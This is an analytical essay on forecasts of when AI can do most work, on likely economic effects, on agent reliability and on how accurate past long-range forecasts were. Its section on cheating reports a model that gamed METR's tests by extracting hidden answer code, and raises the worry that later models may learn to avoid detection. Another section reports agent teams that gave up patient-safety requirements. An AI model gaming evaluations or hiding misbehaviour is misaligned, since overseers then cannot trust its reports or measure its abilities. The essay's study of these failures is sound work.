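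The spread of opinion is more informative than any of these dates. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the survey may attract people who are optimistic about their own field, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

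### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round of April and May 2026, which asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

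- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a human professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is close to what degree (b) needs, though its cost limit is generous. An AI accountant that cost five times a human accountant's salary would count as AGI, but few firms would use one. The definition also leaves out physical work, so the forecast is only a minimum for degree (c).

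The panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It is easy to misquote these dates, because they apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough unconditional forecast:

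0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039

0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050

0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

The typical expert thinks the chance of AGI existing by 2050 is somewhat below 50%, although "median 2050" sounds like even odds.

Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear resolution, but makes the answer partly a forecast of opinion. Panellists might take years to accept that AGI had arrived, or might accept it too soon. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes a worse problem in an earlier round. Panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI in 2030, but the institute reported their answers as the probability of each description coming true. It later corrected the wording. The AGI question, unlike the earlier one, asks for a probability.

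The panel's forecasts may already be out of date. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

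Dates also depend heavily on who answers and what they are asked to imagine. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports another survey, in which forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every mental task. The group described the participants' timelines as fairly aggressive, and people who expect fast progress are probably more likely to fill in a survey on its website.

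### The case for 2027

Among detailed forecasts, the one with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. This means AI so useful that an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers, even the world's best, than do without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would more than meet the panel's definition of AGI, about two decades before the panel's median date.

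The forecast depends largely on a new estimate from METR. METR judged that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 2^0.8. The same conversion gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end.

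They then use several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at judging which experiments are worth running | Progress keeps its recent pace and gets no faster | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the boost to their work that staff report from AI | The boost keeps growing exponentially, and staff judge it correctly | Mid-2028 |
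| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The shares keep changing as they have recently | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained from each point on an index of AI ability | Each further point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone can produce a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
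| Run the group's full simulation, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | The simulation is otherwise sound | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the simulation must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because growth is then slower than in most of the remaining runs.

A simpler calculation from August shows how such an extrapolation works. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate when AI will be so good at programming that a company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI. They start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an engineer's coding. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

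months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was currently 2, that an uplift of 20 was needed, and that the doubling time was five months. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

Today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in April, while a METR experiment measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low because keen AI users were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030. If growth stays exponential, a wrong starting figure delays the date by only a year or two, but an end to the exponential trend would delay it far more.

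The agreement between the November methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on figures from one company. The METR estimate was also very surprising, since in August even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the pace of AI research has changed or the estimate is too high. The estimate deserves some doubt because it is surprising and has a wide error range.

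The three forecasters also disagreed considerably in August. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated programmer was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. They now agree much more closely, mainly because of a single report.

Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

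### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, however, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the laboratory's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published in late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the change was very recent.

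In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI ran a more direct test. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent one, developed by human researchers, that the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

This is only one task, and newer models have come out since the ones that failed it. But it tests the ability that the 2027 forecast most depends on. An AI that writes code quickly can speed up a laboratory where researchers still choose the ideas, and in that case METR's estimate would be correct. To replace those researchers, AI must also come up with good ideas, and rapid early progress in coding does not show how long that will take.

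For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The company researchers' views should be taken seriously because they see unpublished results, though working among people who have bet their careers on rapid progress may bias them.

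Degree (b) could arrive without any runaway loop. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. The gains were steady and spread across many kinds of work. If the trend continues, AI's success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

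"Success" here means work of minimally sufficient quality, and the study chose tasks that a language model could at least attempt. An office job also involves noticing what needs doing, remembering last year's mistakes and dealing with angry clients. But the trend reaches high success rates two decades before 2050, which leaves plenty of time for progress on these harder parts. The panel's 40% for 2050 looks low only if that progress is similarly fast.

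### Robots and physical work

Most of these forecasts leave out physical work, but the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues included some. Its respondents expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years, but not to install the electrical wiring in a new house until 2040, 17 years after the survey. Wiring is harder because every house is different and a mistake inside a wall can start a fire.

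Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe three levels that robots might reach by 2030:

- Under slow progress, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Under moderate progress, they wash dishes as quickly as people do, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that a human driver can.
- Under rapid progress, they can assist in any home or factory in the world.

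A machine counts as able to do the work only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance that AI as a whole would make moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Respondents chose the level of progress that fitted best overall and could still expect robots to lag behind, so this isn't a forecast for robots alone.

Robots already do a lot of work in places that people have arranged for them. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, most of them in factories, where the parts arrive in the same position every time. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, within areas that their operators have tested. Degree (c) requires machines that can also work in unfamiliar places that nobody has arranged for them, such as a stranger's kitchen.

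Robots lag partly because they have few examples to learn from. Language models learned from the huge amount of text already online, but there is no comparable record of how much force a hand uses to turn a stiff tap. Companies have to collect that data with real robots or imitate it in simulations, which get details such as friction slightly wrong.

Factories would then have to build the robots. Replacing everyone at work at a given moment could take up to 800 million of them. The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so robot factories on the same scale would need about nine years to build that many, if none wore out. How soon robot production could reach 90 million a year depends on its growth rate:

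| Starting point | Growth | 90 million a year by about |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 | Doubles every year | 2038 |
| 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025 | Doubles every two years | 2051 |
| 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 | 9% a year, the average of the previous decade | 2081 |

The research firm Omdia estimated the first figure, and the industrial figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics. Doubling every year is possible for a while. American factories raised their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. But that was a war economy in which the government bought every plane, and the first row of the table would require nearly 13 doublings. Robots that help build robots would make fast growth easier to sustain.

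So even if a capable, affordable robot went on sale in the early 2030s, building enough of them to do nearly all physical work by 2050 would require growth close to the top of this range. By 2100, manufacturing is unlikely to be the obstacle unless such a robot arrives very late.

### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues also asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public what would follow if AI did become this capable. Their longest forecasts run to 2050. If AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year. They also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, with only about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, due to AI.

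These economists therefore expect most adults to have or want jobs 20 years after machines could do most of the work. They cite regulation, shortages of infrastructure and the slow spread of earlier technologies. If they are right, degree (c) could be largely feasible by 2030 and still be nowhere near adoption in 2050. Karger and colleagues also find that experts disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come.

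Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, consider faster changes over a shorter period. Their three scenarios for the United States end in 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) and 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？*, give the main figures:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Economy in 2030, compared with no AI | Share of income going to workers (now about 60%) |
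|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Used for 4% of all tasks | 1.6% larger | 59.4% |
| Substantial | Can do half of all knowledge work on its own | 8.3% larger | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Better than people at most knowledge work, and quickly adopted | 32.4% larger | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double the economy about every five years. The gap between this and the economists' 3.5% comes largely from the speed of adoption. Anton Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even very capable AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Korinek works for Anthropic, which has an interest in people taking large effects seriously, but the paper covers modest effects too. The paper leaves out robots, so even the extreme scenario reaches only degree (b). Korinek expects the next year or two to show which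 path the economy is on.

Other economists' forecasts range even more widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Acemoglu's figure is for the AI that he thought firms could profitably use around 2024, so we can infer little from it about machines that can do whole jobs.

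### How a few stubborn tasks hold back the rest

Economists who expect modest growth often point to bottlenecks. If an AI designs a house in a minute but the builders still take six months, the house is finished hardly any sooner. As automated goods become cheap, people also spend more of their money on whatever still needs human labour. This is part of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time.

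A simple model shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose that machines do most tasks at no cost, that a share s of tasks still needs people, and that everyone moves into those tasks. Let σ measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with 0 meaning not at all. If σ is below 1, output can grow at most by a factor of:

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks that still needs people | Largest gain if σ = 0 | Largest gain if σ = 0.5 |
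|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The limit disappears if s falls to zero or if σ is 1 or more. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first half.

The model gives a rough estimate of how much degree (b) could raise output without robots. Korinek and colleagues count about 62% of American workers as knowledge workers. If AI did all of their work for free, and the other 38% of work still needed people, output could rise 2.6-fold with σ at 0, or 7-fold with σ at 0.5. Spread over the 24 years to 2050, those gains would add about 4 or 8 percentage points to annual growth. This assumes that all the displaced knowledge workers become competent at the remaining jobs, such as electrician or nurse, so the real gain would be smaller or slower.

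The economists' forecast of 3.5% is therefore reasonable if physical work stays hard to automate. But they gave it for a scenario in which robots can also help in any home or factory, which should make physical work much less of a bottleneck. They would have to defend such a low figure mainly by arguing that adoption will be slow. That is plausible for 2050, since power stations and hospitals last for decades, but less plausible for 2100.

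### The forecasts side by side

Degree (a), in which computers plan production while people work and decide, needs none of these breakthroughs. The table matches each of the other forecasts to the closest degree of dependence. Several of the percentages are estimated for dates between the published ones, and the panel's are the products calculated above. The HLMI forecast assumes no major disruption to science, and the 2027 forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown.

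| Forecast | Closest degree | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | (c) | Just over 50% | Just under 80% |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | (c) | About 20% | Just under 50% |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, Adamczewski | (c) | Just over 20% | Just under 80% |
| AGI, experts, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | (b) | About 40% | 80% |
| AGI, superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | (b) | Just over 40% | 80% |
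| Every mental task, forecasters surveyed by the AI Futures Project | (b) | Over 50%, with a median of 2030 | No figure |
| All white-collar work, Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | (b) | At least 35% to 65%, the range for before 2028 | No figure |
| Work in the United States after rapid AI progress, Karger and colleagues | Adoption of (c) | 55% of adults still in the labour force | No forecast |
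| Three scenarios for the United States, Korinek and colleagues | (b) | Scenarios end in 2030 | No forecast |

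## Could a society depend on these systems?

Most of the forecasts above are about when machines will be able to do a job. Doing it dependably for years is harder. If an AI writes a bad report, someone can ask for another, but a system that sends food to a city's shops must fail far less often. When it does fail, it should fail safely, for instance by repeating yesterday's deliveries instead of cancelling today's. It must also do what people meant. A program rewarded for reducing recorded shortages could stop recording them instead of keeping the shelves full.

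### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent:

chance of success = p^n

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time. Its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 36%.

Checking greatly reduces mistakes. Suppose a checker catches nine mistakes in ten, never rejects good work, and sends each rejected step back until it passes. If q is the chance of a mistake in each attempt at a step, the chance that an accepted step contains a mistake is 0.1 × q / (1 − 0.9 × q), or roughly a tenth of q when q is small.

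| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 95%, with checking | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99%, with checking | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9%, with checking | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

People also make mistakes, and research mentioned by METR (2026) suggests that they fail 0.5% to 1% of the time even on trivial tasks. Societies cope because people check one another's work and can correct most mistakes later. The formula is therefore too pessimistic for any job in which a mistake can safely go uncorrected until someone notices it.

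Backup systems provide much less protection when their failures share a cause. If three independent systems each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from a flaw that all three have, they fail together about one time in 1,000, and adding a fourth system with the same flaw hardly helps.

This is a particular problem for AI, because thousands of organisations can run copies of one model, all with the same flaws. A checker built on that model would probably miss many of its mistakes. Trying again may not help either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

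Shared flaws also make systems fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each lose their AI on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one hospital loses its AI on a typical day, and nearby hospitals can take some of its patients. If the failures all have the same cause, every hospital loses its AI on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous because the nearby hospitals have lost their AI too.

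### The outages of November 2026

Society already depends on shared systems, as a run of outages in November 2026 showed. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives the dates and stated causes. On 11 November, email and other Microsoft office tools failed around the world, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network halted American flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such halt in 25 years. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day.

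There is no evidence that AI systems caused these outages or that the outages were related. The government and the companies said there was no sign of a cyberattack, and Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on fixes for security flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and AI had helped to find those flaws. If AI keeps finding flaws quickly, organisations will have to install more fixes in a hurry, and any of them can break something.

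The halt to flights was at least safe, because planes on the ground can wait. A system that runs hospitals or distributes food has no equally safe way to stop. Its designers would have to provide backups, such as stockpiles, simpler software, or staff who still know how to do the work by hand.

### How reliable are AI agents now?

METR's "time horizons" are the best-known measure. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. At the 80% horizon it should succeed four times in five. Metavert lists both, using METR's data:

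| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

Stronger models have come out since April, but the gap between what a model can sometimes do and what it can do reliably is still informative. A model that can sometimes do two days' work may be fairly reliable only for a morning's work, and few employers would call an 80% success rate reliable.

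METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. Its fitted curve gives a rough idea:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a β of about 0.8, which puts its 99% horizon at about three and a half minutes and its 99.9% horizon at about 12 seconds. These figures extrapolate the curve into the region where it fits worst. METR finds that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve. It also finds that reasonable alternatives to this curve can double the 80% horizon of recent models.

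### Cheating on tasks

Time horizons also depend on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

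The usual explanation is "reward hacking". Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that this can teach a model to exploit loopholes unless developers design the training tasks carefully.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but the problem extends beyond that model. According to Metavert, METR judged in a May 2026 report that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

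Even a low rate of cheating matters for a system that works all day, because an agent that cheated on 1% of its tasks would have a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so the rate in a real tax office could be much lower or higher than in METR's tests.

### Why teams of agents can be less safe

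An AI-run administration would consist of many agents working together, so tests of single agents may not predict how it would behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which requirement to give up. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

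Teams gave up far more safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. On a task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on another.

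Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in crowds where everyone expects someone else to help. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results much less well.

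Having agents review each other's work or share a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. The experiments used only Anthropic's models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently. Still, the remedy is easy to adopt and familiar, since hospitals and airlines also give named people responsibility for safety.

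### The standards of aviation and power grids

Safety rules for airliners require any failure that would probably destroy the plane to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can achieve this with imperfect parts by adding backups. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. To keep failures independent, manufacturers route cables separately and may have different teams write the software for backup computers.

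Power grids have a looser standard. American planners commonly aim to have enough generating capacity on all but one day in ten years, and operators run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one power station or major line. Excluding major storms, customers still lose power for roughly two hours a year on average, so the supply works about 99.98% of the time.

Mythos Preview failed about one in five three-hour tasks, and no general-purpose AI agent has shown reliability anywhere near aviation's standard. The comparison is not exact, because a failed programming task seldom hurts anyone and a plane can survive many faults. But an AI in a power grid's control room would have to make dangerous mistakes extremely rarely, or work within limits that other equipment enforces.

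High reliability would also be hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, testers need it to complete about 3,000 varied tasks without a failure. The suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure. AI would accumulate those hours in under four hours if it replaced all 800 million people at work at any given moment, but society would already depend on it by then.

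### Will reliability catch up?

Optimists expect reliability to follow ability, because developers can measure failures and train models to avoid them. The record so far supports this view, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Metavert gives a doubling time of about 129 days. If that applied to the whole curve for Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon would reach an eight-hour working day in late 2028. Each further tenfold cut in failures would take about a year and a half, so AI would fail only one such task in a million by about 2034.

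That calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which seems unlikely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks also have clear, automatically scored answers, unlike most jobs.

Pessimists expect reliability to lag because training rewards a high score whether or not the result is what people wanted. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI kept improving exponentially at some work but was weaker at tasks that need judgement. Models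 also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

Training could even hide the problem. METR was partly reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. If later models appear to behave much better, they may have either improved or learned to avoid detection.

The disagreement is largely about how much of a society's work people can check. Degree (a), in which computers only plan production, is relatively easy to check. Given a plan and its shadow prices, a short, separately written program can confirm that the plan uses no more than is available and that no better plan exists, though it can't verify that the factories reported honestly. Much routine administration is also checkable, because auditors can sample decisions and citizens can appeal. By contrast, a school reform may take 15 years to show results, which is far too slow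 to train on. For checkable work, dependable AI could arrive a few years after capable AI, well before 2050. For other work, the delay could be much longer, and no existing trend measures it.

### Should AI make the decisions?

Even if AI were perfectly reliable, the question of who should be in charge would remain, and AI companies argued about it publicly in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited past remarks in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, favoured turning over "life-critical" decisions. Supporters argue that once AI demonstrably prevents deaths better than people do, as they suggest driverless cars could, refusing to use it becomes irrational or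 even unethical.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. Anthropic said that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

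The three executives' public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, since all of them say that people should stay in control while their companies automate more and more work. Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to an economic plan. Calculating the plan is a task, while choosing between hospitals and lower taxes is government, and a system that does the first can easily end up doing the second. Statistics can't settle that choice in the way that crash data can show a car drives better than a person. Voters could reasonably refuse to hand the choice over however capable the machines became, which would rule out the Venus Project's design but not computer-planned socialism.

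People could also lose control without voting to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A parliament might keep the legal right to reject the economic plan, but if no one could understand the plan or run the economy without it, rejecting it could leave the shops empty.

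## How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

Researchers and forecasters often predict that capable machines will arrive decades from now. People made similar forecasts in the 1960s about computers, robots and automated economies, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how accurate those forecasts were.

### The RAND study of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes the best-known early attempt at long-range forecasting, run for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. The experts never met. They filled in four questionnaires and saw a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, so nobody could sway the others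 by rank or eloquence. This procedure, called the Delphi method, produced median dates for more than 130 developments.

The automation panel expected something close to degree (c), in which machines do nearly all work. It predicted that automated offices and services would displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s, and that robots would collect garbage, inspect sewers and do housework by 1990. Gordon and Helmer thought the new economy might need only the most able people to manage it, and that earning a living could become a privilege.

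*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) looks back at the study for RAND. Bauman counts artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the correct predictions and control of gravity among the wrong ones, but gives no overall score. The forecasts below had uneven results.

| Forecast in 1964 | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1969 |
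| Computers widely make decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Common in companies, but no country plans its economy this way |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 | Not yet |
| Fusion power | 1986 | No commercial power station yet |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not until the 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet |
| People on Mars | 2000 | Not yet |
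| 8 billion people | 2100 | 2022 |

The IQ forecast also shows that agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. In the third round, the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025, which included roughly the right date. After more feedback and a clearer question, that range narrowed to 1984–2000 and no longer included it. Across all the repeated questions, the typical spread shrank to five-eighths of its original size.

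Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that contributors to another Delphi forecast, from 1969, later found it over-optimistic, and that many had lost faith in the whole project.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research group, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45% received an average rating of at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communications and the widespread use of computers in business,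 while human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives came near the bottom.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included transport, health, materials and aerospace. Albright attributes this to strong trends in computing that were already under way in 1967 and continued. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, adds that electronics was also the one large area where projecting the pace of the mid-1960s would have underestimated later change. Kahn and Wiener could therefore be right about which computing technologies would arrive and still underestimate how far they would advance.

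Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts on their main list, but fewer than half came true. Muehlhauser rejects the more charitable reading that they meant only that most of the items had a good chance. They described 25 further innovations as "less likely" and put these within a factor of five of even odds, which allows probabilities as high as 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were more than 83% likely.

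Older forecasts did no better. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts were only slightly more accurate than non-experts. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a problem for anyone designing a society around machines that don't exist yet.

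### Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns is the boldest version of the argument from history, has made so many predictions for specific years that several people have scored them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) recruited volunteers to judge 172 predictions for 2009 from a book Kurzweil published in 1999. Volunteers later judged the book's predictions for 2019.

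| Predictions | Judge | True or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% |
| 172 for 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 30% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | About 24% |
| 147 made since the 1990s | Kurzweil | 86% |
| The Wikipedia list that an admirer cited for the 86% | Dan Luu, a programmer | 7% |

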